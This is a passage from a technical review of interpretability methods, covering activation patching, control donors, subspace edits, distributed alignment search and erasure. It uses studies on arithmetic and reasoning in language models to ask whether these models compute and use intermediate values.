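A patch should count as a success only if it produces the counterfactual answer, not just any different answer. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports patches on a 9-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. In one example, the donor's intermediate value was 12 and the recipient's remaining step was to add three, so the counterfactual answer was 15, while the donor's answer was 11. Of 384 patches, 13 changed the answer, but none produced the counterfactual answer. One of the 13 produced the donor's intermediate value. The patches came from only 16 pairs of problems, so they provide much less evidence than 384 separate problems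 would.

### Control donors

The most basic control is a self-patch, which replaces a state with itself. If the output changes, the code has a bug. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) ran this check, which left every answer margin exactly the same, before moving a word's states from one version of a model to another.

A donor with the same intermediate value tests whether the patch carries anything else that affects the answer. For the sticker problem, 14 + 7 − 10 = 11 would work, because its first two numbers also add to 21. If the patch carries only the 21, the model should still answer 17. An answer of 19 would suggest that the patch carried the 14, and an answer of 15 would suggest that it carried the 7.

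A donor problem with the same answer as the original, such as 15 + 8 − 6 = 17, tests whether the patch transfers a finished answer. The model would still answer 17 if it copied the donor's answer, but would answer 19 if it used the donor's intermediate value, 23.

In an early study of how language models do arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual attention modules and MLPs, rather than whole states, in questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?". In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the MLPs in the second half of the network had a large effect at the last token. They could have been supplying the result or carrying the numbers needed to calculate it. When Stolfo and colleagues used same-answer donors, pairing questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, those MLPs' share of the total MLP effect fell from 40.2% to 4.4%.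 It fell similarly in three other models. The numbers differed in both experiments, so this is good evidence that the MLPs supply information about the result. The effect of the attention modules changed much less, which suggests that they bring the numbers to the last token.

These questions had only one step, so the result was the final answer and there was no intermediate value to find. Stolfo and colleagues also tried questions with three numbers, but GPT-J got fewer than 10% of them right, so they fine-tuned a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, until it got about 40% right. In the fine-tuned model, the share fell only from 24.7% to 13.6% when the answers matched. It may not have fallen further because two such questions can have the same answer but different intermediate values, which the same MLPs might supply. However, the share had also fallen by about half before the fine-tuning, when those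 MLPs had much less influence overall, so I wouldn't conclude much from this result.

Patching from a random donor measures how much damage a patch does regardless of its content. The donor can be an unrelated problem with the same wording or a random vector of the same length as the real state. The unrelated problem is usually the fairer comparison, since a random vector may disrupt the model in ways no real state would.

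### Word problems answered directly

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, used patching to study how models solve word problems without writing any steps. They argue that a model first works out which operation the problem calls for, which they call abstraction, and then does the arithmetic, which they call computation.

Part of their evidence comes from ordinary testing, which suggests that written steps help mainly with the arithmetic. Across four models, writing out steps raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 62.8 percentage points. The gain was 58.7 points when the models only had to evaluate a given expression, and 6.7 points when they only had to write the expression using letters, such as x × (y/60).

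For the patching experiments, Cheng and colleagues generated 3,600 simple problems from 1,200 templates, with numbers no larger than 50. They replaced the state at the last token of one problem (the recipient) with the state from another (the donor), one layer at a time. In one example, the donor was 5 + 3 = 8 and the recipient was 11 − 7 = 4. The model should answer 18 (11 + 7) if the patch carries over only the operation, and 8 if it carries over the whole problem.

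In Llama-3 8B, the results depended on the layer:

- At layers 13–14, the probability of 18 rose. The last token seemed to know by then that it should add, but later layers still fetched the recipient's own numbers.
- At layers 15–16, the probability of 18 fell and that of 8 continued to rise, as the donor's numbers began to arrive along with its operation.
- By layer 18, the probability of 8 had levelled off. In a separate test, the MLP in this layer had the largest effect of any MLP, which suggests that it does much of the calculation.

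Cheng and colleagues also used donors with letters instead of numbers. When they inserted states from an "x − y" problem into 5 + 3 = 8, the model favoured 2, the result of 5 − 3. This is stronger evidence that the patch moved the operation, because the donor had no numbers to copy. The effect was nearly the same when the two problems had unrelated wording, and it also appeared with multiplication and division. The same stages occurred at later layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

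This shows that a direct answer can involve distinct internal stages, and that a model will apply an operation from one problem to the numbers of another. But the results are curves of probabilities, so they don't show how often a patch changes the answer in individual problems. More importantly for the sticker problem, the patches transferred operations and never an intermediate value such as a + b. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the problems with two operations, so Cheng and colleagues tested those problems only in the Qwen models, where they again transferred the operations from problems with letters.

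### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Intermediate values are easier to locate in models that have a fixed place for them. CODI is a method for training a model to reason in vectors instead of words. In the experiments below, the model usually produces six of these vectors before answering, and each one is fed back in as the next input. The same model also learns to write out its steps, and CODI trains its internal state just before the answer to be similar whether it reasons in vectors or in words. Coconut, an earlier method, gradually replaces written steps with vectors during training.

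These models write no steps, but they do extra computation between the question and the answer. Their training also uses written solutions that contain the intermediate values. A positive result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model forms such values when it answers immediately.

It is worth checking that the model needs the vectors before patching them. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) cut the sequence of vectors short and checked whether the answer changed. The models rarely needed any vectors to reach their usual answers on two datasets of logic problems, but they did need some on arithmetic problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could either use the vectors or answer directly, so that both ways of answering had the same training. On arithmetic, using the vectors improved accuracy by 5.9 points in a CODI model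 based on GPT-2 but reduced it by 2.4 points in one based on Llama 3.2 1B.

A separate patching experiment on a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B shows why it is useful to include donor problems with the same intermediate values. In a typical problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The model's third vector represents the 8, and its fifth represents the 16. Accuracy didn't change when these vectors were replaced with averages from other problems that had the same intermediate values, while averages from problems with different values lowered it notably.

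Putting a new value in the fifth vector produced the answer implied by that value much more often than a random vector did, but still not very often. That may be because the model could also calculate from the prompt, which still contained the original numbers. When those numbers were blurred by averaging the prompt's states over many versions of the problem, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% in a normal run, and vectors averaged over problems with the same intermediate values did equally well. The vectors therefore provide intermediate values the model can use, but they are not its only source of information.

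#### A swap that works only in the early vectors

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model with three layers on chains of calculations. The shortest multi-step problems have three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and work as follows:

s₂ = x₁ × x₂ + 1

s₃ = s₂ × x₃ + 1

The model keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 50. The intermediate value is s₂, and the answer is s₃. A probe could read s₂ at all six vectors.

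Liang and Pan then swapped states between problems that had the same x₃ but different values of s₂. The table shows how often the swap changed the model's answer to that of the donor problem.

| Position of the swap | Answers that became the donor's |
|---|---|
| Marker before the first vector | 90.1% |
| First vector | 80.1% |
| Second vector | 71.5% |
| Fifth vector | 0.5% |
| Sixth vector | 0% |

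The answer position can often get s₂ from the fifth vector, even though swapping that vector alone has almost no effect. Liang and Pan let the answer position attend to only one at a time of the vectors and the markers before and after them. Accuracy was 4.9% with only the first marker available, 97% with only the second vector and 47% with only the fifth. Redundancy probably explains the swap results. A swap at the first marker changes all the vectors that follow, while a swap at the fifth vector leaves the original value in the earlier ones.

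The choice of pairs can also make it impossible to tell whether the model uses the donor's s₂ or just copies the donor's answer. Suppose that x₃ is 3 in both problems, and s₂ is 7 in the recipient and 12 in the donor. The recipient's answer is 22 and the donor's is 37. The model will answer 37 if it uses the donor's s₂, since 12 × 3 + 1 = 37, but also if it copies the donor's answer. If x₃ were 4 in the donor, the donor's answer would be 49, and 37 would be expected only if the model used the donor's s₂.

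Other results from Liang and Pan make copying unlikely. A probe could not read x₃ from the six vectors. They also corrupted x₃ in the question and then inserted states from the correct run. This restored the right answer when they inserted the states at the answer position, but never when they inserted them at the six vectors. The vectors apparently don't contain x₃, so they can't contain an answer that depends on it. But they could still contain copies of x₁ and x₂, which would be enough to calculate s₂ later.

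The step-by-step pattern did not extend to long problems. With four or more steps after the first input, only the last one or two intermediate values were usually readable, and patching the vectors had less effect for inputs that came early in the chain.

#### Swapping what later tokens read

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, swapped different parts of a transformer's cache between problems to find out which part carries the intermediate value. The cache stores a key and a value vector for each position at each layer. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that position, and the value vector is the content they receive from it.

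In their example, Alice starts the recipient problem with 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls. In the donor problem, she has 11 red balls left. If the model combines these with the 8 blue balls from the recipient problem, it should answer 19. Ding and colleagues mainly measured how often the counterfactual answer became the most likely of a fixed set of candidates, usually four. That is easier than writing the answer freely, and guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time, so they also checked the main results with freely written answers.

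In a CODI model based on GPT-2, swapping the value vectors for the hidden reasoning steps produced the counterfactual answer almost every time. Swapping them only in middle-to-late layers 8 and 9 (counting from zero) succeeded in 87.5–90.8% of cases, compared with at most 2.9% for the last two layers. Swapping only the keys, or only the current hidden state, had much less effect. The value swap worked 20.3% of the time when it covered only the last position, and at least 98.4% of the time when it covered three or more. As in Liang and Pan's experiment, replacing a single late position seems to leave other copies of the information that the model can use.

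Ding and colleagues used an unusually thorough set of control donors. Some had the same answer as the counterfactual, some had the same intermediate value, and others shared only part of the calculation. These donors were much less effective than exact ones. They conclude that the swap moves information tied to its context, rather than a number that any problem could reuse. When they replaced the late-layer value vectors with those from a random problem of the same type, the original answer remained the most likely candidate in only 21.1% of cases. In this model, those vectors were therefore sufficient to change the answer and important for keeping it.

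This result did not carry over to other models, even closely related ones. Ding and colleagues trained three new models in the style of CODI. These models solved the problems accurately, but swapping the value vectors in the same two layers worked only 4.9–13.8% of the time. In models with 8 billion parameters, swapping the cache from the hidden reasoning steps never worked, while swapping the cache from the prompt worked every time in the main arithmetic test. These larger models may have finished the calculation while reading the prompt or gone back to the prompt when they answered, and the swap can't show which.

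### A whole state contains more than the intermediate value

Even with carefully chosen problems, the model could answer 19 without using the donor's 23. As with a probe, copies of the 15 and the 8 in the state at "more" would be enough, because the model could add them later.

Donors with the same intermediate value do not solve this problem. Replacing 12 and 9 with 14 and 7, which also add up to 21, leaves the answer at 17 whether the model uses the two numbers or their sum.

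In an experiment by Shalev Merin, Qwen2.5-7B had to directly answer problems of the form B = 2 + 3, A = 1 + B. Here B is the intermediate value and A is the answer. The paired problems had the same answer but different values of B. For example, the donor for this problem might be B = 2 + 1, A = 3 + B. Both answers are 6, but using the donor's B in the recipient gives 1 + 3 = 4, which is the answer to neither problem.

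Replacing the whole state at the end of the equation for B produced this counterfactual answer in 87% of 1,000 pairs, but it mostly did so by changing one of the inputs, because the position tested was the token of the equation's last number. Replacing only the part of the state that represented that number produced the answer in 88% of pairs. Replacing the part that represented B, apart from the copied numbers, produced it in 4%. The 87% result therefore does not by itself show that the model had computed B there and used it.

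The same concern applies to the experiments on hidden vectors, though those vectors are at positions after the question rather than at one of its numbers. To separate the intermediate value from its inputs, a researcher has to replace only the directions that represent the value.

### Inserting states from a written solution

Patching can also show that a model is able to use information it would not have formed without help. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) used the same GSM8K question for the donor and recipient runs but changed the instructions, so that the model wrote out its steps in the donor run and was told to give only the answer in the recipient run. The experiment inserted the state from one token of the written solution at the last token of the direct-answer prompt and let the model continue.

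Without patching, LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the questions correctly in the direct-answer run, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 19.8%. At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the questions in LLaMA and 99.7% in Qwen. These high rates partly reflect the number of attempts, because the experiment tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers, or around 2,400 patches for a 150-token solution in a 32-layer model. In LLaMA, the average patch succeeded about 20–31% of the time, depending on the depth of the layer. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked, so the content of the inserted state mattered in most cases but not all.

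Many of the patched models also stopped answering directly. After a patch, LLaMA sometimes wrote out a full solution despite its instructions. It was right 62.5% of the time when it did this, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, which is not much better than without a patch. So much of the improvement seems to come from patches that made the model work through the problem in writing.

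The patches don't seem to have helped mainly by supplying intermediate results. In LLaMA, patches using states from the tokens where those results appear succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 41.8% for states from verbs, and the gap was even larger in Qwen. States from the first quarter of the solution also worked better than those from the last quarter, although more of the intermediate results would be available by the end.

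Even if a swapped-in state did supply an intermediate result, it would come from a run in which the model had already written some of its working or was about to. The swap could show that the model can finish a calculation from that result, but not that the model forms the result when it answers directly. To test that, the swapped-in state must also come from a direct-answer run.

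## Setting the intermediate value alone to a counterfactual number

Changing only the part of a state that represents the intermediate value is a more precise experiment than swapping whole states. In the sticker problem, 12 + 9 − 4 = 17, an experimenter could change the intermediate value from 21 to 30 without changing the model's copies of the 12, the 9 and the 4. The counterfactual answer is then 30 − 4 = 26.

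The hard part is finding what to change. A state in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model is a list of 3,584 numbers, and a value such as 21 usually corresponds to a pattern across many of them.

### Five ways to edit a value

In the formulas below, h is the recipient's state at one position and layer, and h′ is the edited state from which the model continues.

The simplest edit reuses a linear probe. If W is the probe's weight vector, moving the state along W raises the value that the probe reads. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used

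h′ = h + αd, with d = W/|W|

Dividing by |W|, the length of the weight vector, makes d one unit long, so α is the distance moved. They set α to 2. A researcher could instead choose α to reach a particular value, since moving by α raises the probe's reading by α|W|. These probes predict the base-2 logarithm of a number, so going from 21 to 30 requires a rise of log₂(30/21), or about 0.51, and α should be 0.51/|W|.

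A model may not store a value along the direction that best predicts it. In the adding network that Geiger, Lu and colleagues built by hand in 2021, the probe's direction partly included the unit that held the final total, so editing along that direction changed the wrong quantity.

Another edit uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, joined the states of all tokens after one layer into a single vector H and computed its top ten components. They chose the component p that correlated best with the value they wanted to change, and rescaled H along it:

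H′ = H + (r − 1)(p·H)p

Here p·H measures how far H extends along p. Setting r to 2 doubles that amount, setting r to 0 removes it, and a negative r reverses its sign.

A third method compares averages. Let μ(21) be the average state over many problems whose intermediate value is 21, and μ(30) the average over problems where it is 30. If the two sets of problems are otherwise alike, most of the unrelated content cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used an edit of this kind. For the stickers, it would be

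h′ = h + P(μ(30) − μ(21))

P is a projection that keeps only the part of the difference lying in a small subspace. The data determine how far the state moves, so there is no α to choose.

Subspace replacement takes the new value from a donor problem instead of an average. With h_D for the donor's state,

h′ = h + P(h_D − h)

The edited state matches the donor's inside the subspace and is unchanged outside it. If P kept every direction, this would be a whole-state patch. Shalev Merin, who calls the edit a clamp, finds the subspace from class means. As in the variance-based operation swap, the method first subtracts the average state of each family of problems. It then averages what remains for each value, and these class means span the subspace. The test uses families other than those used to find the subspace.

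The last method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the subspace from the test itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it. It works as follows:

1. Choose a position, a layer and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Rotate the recipient's and the donor's states with the same matrix R.
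3. Replace the first k coordinates of the recipient's rotated state with the donor's, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the model continue, and compare its answer with the counterfactual answer.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the counterfactual answer more likely, keeping the model's own weights fixed.
6. After training on many pairs, measure the hit rate on new ones. (Papers on DAS call the hit rate interchange intervention accuracy.)

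Geiger and colleagues explain the need for a rotation with a tiny network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The network should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. With inputs 0 and 1, the total is 0.60, so the answer is "false". Suppose we try to change the first input to 1 by copying h₁ from a run in which both inputs are 1. The total becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is still "false", although it should now be "true". The edit fails because the hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20°, so neither unit corresponds to one input. If we undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate and rotate back, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

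*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the output. In the original method, the researcher has to find a suitable number of dimensions, k, by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents Boundless DAS, which learns this number by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1.

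### What the model should answer after the edit

As with a whole-state patch, only the exact counterfactual answer counts as a success. The answer should also change with the edited value across a range of values. For example, 22 should give 18 and 25 should give 21. Otherwise, the edit may only be a way to produce one particular answer.

Changing the rest of the problem makes the test harder. The table shows what should happen when 21 becomes 30, compared with an edit that just adds 9 to the answer and one that makes the model always answer 26.

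| What happens after Maya has 21 stickers | Normal answer | Model uses 30 | Edit adds 9 to the answer | Edit forces 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She uses 4 | 17 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| She gets 4 more | 25 | 34 | 34 | 26 |
| She gives away a third | 14 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| She wants 40; how many more does she need? | 19 | 10 | 28 | 26 |

The first two rows can't distinguish an edited sum from an edited answer, because adding 9 to the sum also adds 9 to the answer. The same is true of every problem of the form a + b − c. A convincing test needs some problems in which the next operation makes the answer change by a different amount than the intermediate value.

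Zhu and colleagues used a much looser standard, counting any answer larger than the original as a success. They asked Mistral-7B 1,000 addition questions with four-digit numbers and added their probe direction at six consecutive layers, repeating the edit for each new token. The best result was 0.73, at layers 14–19, well above the baseline of adding the normalised state itself. They conclude that the encoded numbers have a causal effect on the output. The result supports an effect on the size of the answer, but it doesn't show that the model calculates with the number the probe decodes. The probe was also trained to decode the model's final answer, so the edit didn't target an intermediate value. The edit may have been too imprecise for a stricter test, since the probes' readings were within 1% of the true number less than half the time.

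One of their patching examples meets the exact standard. When the model was asked for the sum of 5678 and 1234, replacing its state at the digit 5 with the state from a 9 made it answer 10,912, which is 9678 + 1234. But this patch changed an input rather than an intermediate value, and it did so at the input's own token, where an input is easiest to change.

Matsumoto and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to solve equations with up to five additions and subtractions, which it learned to do almost perfectly. Across equations of the form a − (b − c), one component in layer 3 had a correlation of 0.973 with b. In the equation 617 − (555 − 602) = 664, where b is 555, rescaling that component by different amounts moved the model's answer to anywhere between about 200 and 1,000.

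If the other two numbers are still 617 and 602, b must be 1,219 minus the answer, so an answer of 700 implies that b is 519. Matsumoto and colleagues used this to predict how large the component should be for each b. To check the prediction, they changed b in the question, ran the model without any edit and measured the component. The predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of 0.986 and an R² of 0.687, so they rose and fell together closely but did not match exactly.

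The best component in layer 4 also correlated strongly with b, at 0.81. But when Matsumoto and colleagues repeated the test there, R² was about −10,600, meaning the squared error was about 10,600 times that of always guessing the average. A researcher who looked only at correlations could have accepted both directions.

This is a good demonstration of the method, but it covers only one equation, and 555 appears in the question. Matsumoto and colleagues count such numbers as intermediate values, but in this report they are inputs. Since only b changed, a component that represented the final answer could also have passed the test. That is unlikely given the correlation of 0.973, because the answer's correlation with b would be only about 0.58 in absolute value if the three numbers varied independently over the same range.

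### Editing a state that the model has written down

Shih and colleagues provide a clearer positive result, though for a value that the model writes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. Each state includes a hidden bit, whose value depends on the order of the moves so far. The rules determine the next hidden bit from the current state and the next move.

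The edit flipped the hidden bit at the token where the model had written it. It was made after layer 12, in a 16-dimensional subspace of the model's state, and left the text unchanged. If the model works from its internal state, it should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Editing equally large subspaces chosen at random, or from outside the 16 dimensions, produced this result in only about 2% of cases.

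Since the next bit can only be 0 or 1, an edit that pushed the output towards the other value could also have scored highly. Shih and colleagues ran two controls for this:

- They kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's output changed with it, matching the actual move more often than the alternative by 0.57 under one set of rules and 0.68 under the other.
- They inserted a state from a real run in which the next bit was the opposite of what the current move required. If the state carried a ready-made next bit, the model should have copied it. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the inserted run in 20%. Under the second, the gap was even wider, at about 80 percentage points.

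The results were even stronger in Mistral-7B, which followed the edited state in 93% and 94% of cases. The effect of a single edit also lasted when Qwen wrote its own sequence of states. Under the second set of rules, Qwen still followed the edited version about 86% of the time at each of the next three states. The effect was weaker under the first set.

This is strong evidence that the model computes from the edited bit. It is weaker evidence about how models produce direct answers, because this model was trained to write down each state and use it for the next one.

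### Steering vectors that push the output

An edit can produce the right output without recreating a state that the model would normally use. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, a common form of steering. They gave a model ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In some prompts they shuffled the example answers so the model could no longer infer the task. A function vector is built from the average output of selected attention heads on the unshuffled prompts. Adding it at the last token of a shuffled prompt can restore the right answer.

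If the vector recreates the model's normal state for the task, copying in that state from a correct prompt should work too. The vector should also work when scaled down to the usual size of the difference between the two prompts' states. The table shows the gain in the right answer's log-probability relative to a competing answer, scaled so that 1 equals the gain from inserting the correct prompt's state at the chosen layer and every later one.

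| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| State from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

At their usual size, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Llama, only the correct vector had an effect. In Qwen, the direction mattered little. Three other meaningful directions, scaled to the same length, scored 0.612–0.665, and a random one scored 0.175.

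These results show that an edit can be effective for reasons that have little to do with the model's ordinary computation. They don't measure how common this is, because Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model where steering worked well. In a related test, they changed which output labels were correct. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse, and part of it remained tied to the same words. The equivalent in arithmetic would be an edit that makes "26" more likely regardless of the question.

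It therefore helps to compare the size of an edit with the difference between real states. Subspace replacement never moves the state further than a whole-state patch would, because a projection can't be longer than the vector it comes from. However, the model may never produce the resulting mixture of donor and recipient states on its own.

### Editing copies of the inputs by mistake

Even an edit of natural size that gives exactly the counterfactual answer may have changed something other than the intermediate value. Suppose a state contains the 12 and the 9, each along its own direction, but not their sum. A probe for the sum will find the diagonal between the two directions. If the donor's first two numbers are 15 and 8, replacing the part of the state along that diagonal raises the total from 21 to 23 by changing the 12 to 13 and the 9 to 10. A later layer that calculates 13 + 10 − 4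 will get 19, the counterfactual answer, although the state never contained the sum.

To prevent this, Shalev Merin removes the copy's directions from the subspace before the edit. If C projects onto the directions that represent a copied digit, each direction u for the intermediate value becomes

u − Cu

In the example, nothing would be left, because the diagonal lies entirely in the span of the copies' directions. The edit would have no effect, as it should when there is no sum to change.

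Shalev Merin tested the effect of setting only the intermediate value to a counterfactual number in Qwen2.5-7B. In problems such as B = 2 + 3, A = 1 + B, the model wrote B and then A. Merin made the edits at the end of the equation for B in the question, six tokens before the model wrote B.

| Part of the state replaced | Pairs in which the model wrote the donor's B |
|---|---|
| Whole state | 96% |
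| Directions for the copied digit | 96% |
| Directions for B, including the copy | 30% |
| Directions for B, without the copy | 2% |

Nearly all of the effect came from the copied digit. Without the last row, the 30% would look like evidence that the model had already worked out B and later used it.

A test this strict should also be checked on cases where it ought to succeed. One token before the model wrote B, the copy-free edit made it write the donor's B in 61% of pairs, compared with 95% for a whole-state patch. At the digit of B that the model had just written, the edit changed the next result, A, in 81% of pairs, compared with 89% for the whole state. Editing a random subspace never worked at either position. Shalev Merin counts a value as used if the edit beats a random subspace by at least 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval above zero, and both results easily meet that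 rule. Shalev Merin acknowledges that they were nearly guaranteed to, because B is the next token in the first case and the current token in the second. Controls on values that the model never writes are harder to pass, and they matter most when an edit fails.

DAS can lead to the same mistake. Geiger and colleagues applied it to BERT, an earlier language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with a hit rate of 100%. The researchers then learned a second rotation inside that subspace to test whether it would split into two parts, one for each word. It split with a hit rate of 97–98%, so the apparent relation was a pair of stored words.

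The same check gave the opposite result in a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The subspace for "the first two objects are equal" could not be split into the objects themselves, with a hit rate of about 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. These hit rates were measured on the same pairs used to train the rotations, which makes the successes a little less impressive. The check could be useful in arithmetic, to test whether the subspace for a + b splits into a and b.

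### Dormant directions

Editing a learned subspace can also change the answer by combining two directions that normally have no effect on it. This happened in the three-unit copying network, where an edit took a difference from a disconnected unit and passed it through a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with John giving a drink to somebody, the model can fill in "Mary". To do this, it tracks whether the repeated name came first or second.

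They used DAS to find one direction for this information in the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They found another in the residual stream after the same layer. MLPs are a likely place for false positives. This one has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on anything later. Any direction v in the hidden units therefore splits into two parts:

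v = v_null + v_row

The MLP's output matrix maps v_null to zero, so only v_row can affect the output. If patching along v_row alone works as well as patching along v, the disconnected part, v_null, isn't responsible for the effect. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues' stand-in for the connected part was the set of dimensions that three important attention heads read.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
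|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: everything | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and replacing all of the MLP's activity slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a larger effect after giving the MLP random weights. The residual stream direction kept much more of its effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem because everything computed at a token position has to pass through it.

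Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. They also show that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, only the third unit carries the input to the output. Patching an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 along that unit gives the correct output, 5, but keeping only the connected part of the direction gives 1.8.

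That example is weaker than it looks, because the 1.8 depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale that part to one unit. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the drop larger, but the calculation gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5, so the rescaled test can't tell the two apart in this network either.

Their criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failed search. The measure of preference can also mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50%, but the answer stays the same.

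Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made GPT-2 XL change its answer to a factual question, for example from Paris to Rome, and this effect was strong. But they learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that only returns the donor's answer would pass the test. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

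Counting how often the model gives the exact counterfactual answer on new problems would have ruled out both doubtful cases, or at least made them much less convincing. A comparison with the whole state is a useful extra check, but it needs some tolerance, because even the valid residual stream direction flipped more answers than the whole state did.

### When the search can fit anything

DAS looks for a rotation, which assumes that the model stores each value along straight directions. Some values may not be stored that way, and finding them may require curved or more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, the test becomes trivial, because any network can appear to carry out any algorithm for its task under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to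 different internal states, that some state at each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network solves the task.

The sticker problem shows roughly why. If every problem produces a distinct state, a flexible enough map could work like a lookup table that labels each state with its a + b. To "set the sum to 30", it could swap in the state from 18 + 12 − 4. The model would then answer 26 because that is its answer to 18 + 12 − 4, whether it adds the first two numbers, works in some other order or has memorised the answer.

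Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. They used a neural network as the map and tested it on the task with Mary and John, in Pythia language models of several sizes. The hit rate reached 100% in models with random weights, which could not do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map worked almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

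The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Their experimental results are harder to dismiss as overfitting because they measured the hit rates on test data that was not used to train the maps.

Linear maps are safer, but a search over them can still fit the desired answer. Geiger and colleagues ran ordinary DAS on small networks with random weights and a 16-dimensional input. It couldn't raise the hit rate when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was many times larger than the input. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a sensible control. Methods that fix the subspace in advance, such as class means, are much less able to fit the desired answer.

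### Erasing the value instead

All of these edits ask whether the model will compute from a new value. Erasing the old value asks whether the model needs it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by repeatedly training a probe and removing the directions it uses. For a single direction v of length one, each step is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

which is the same as rescaling with r = 0. They stop when a new linear probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

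Before any erasure, BERT predicted words from its last layer, where each state has 768 dimensions, with about 94% accuracy. A control experiment removed the same number of random directions as the erasure did, to check whether any damage came from losing the property.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (guessing) | Word accuracy after erasing | Word accuracy after random removal |
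|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could accurately detect the start of a phrase, but BERT didn't need that information at this layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use it in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing the phrase-start information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property hurt BERT's predictions.

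Erasure can also remove related information. As a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. This restored its accuracy for most properties, which suggests that the missing labels could account for the lost accuracy.

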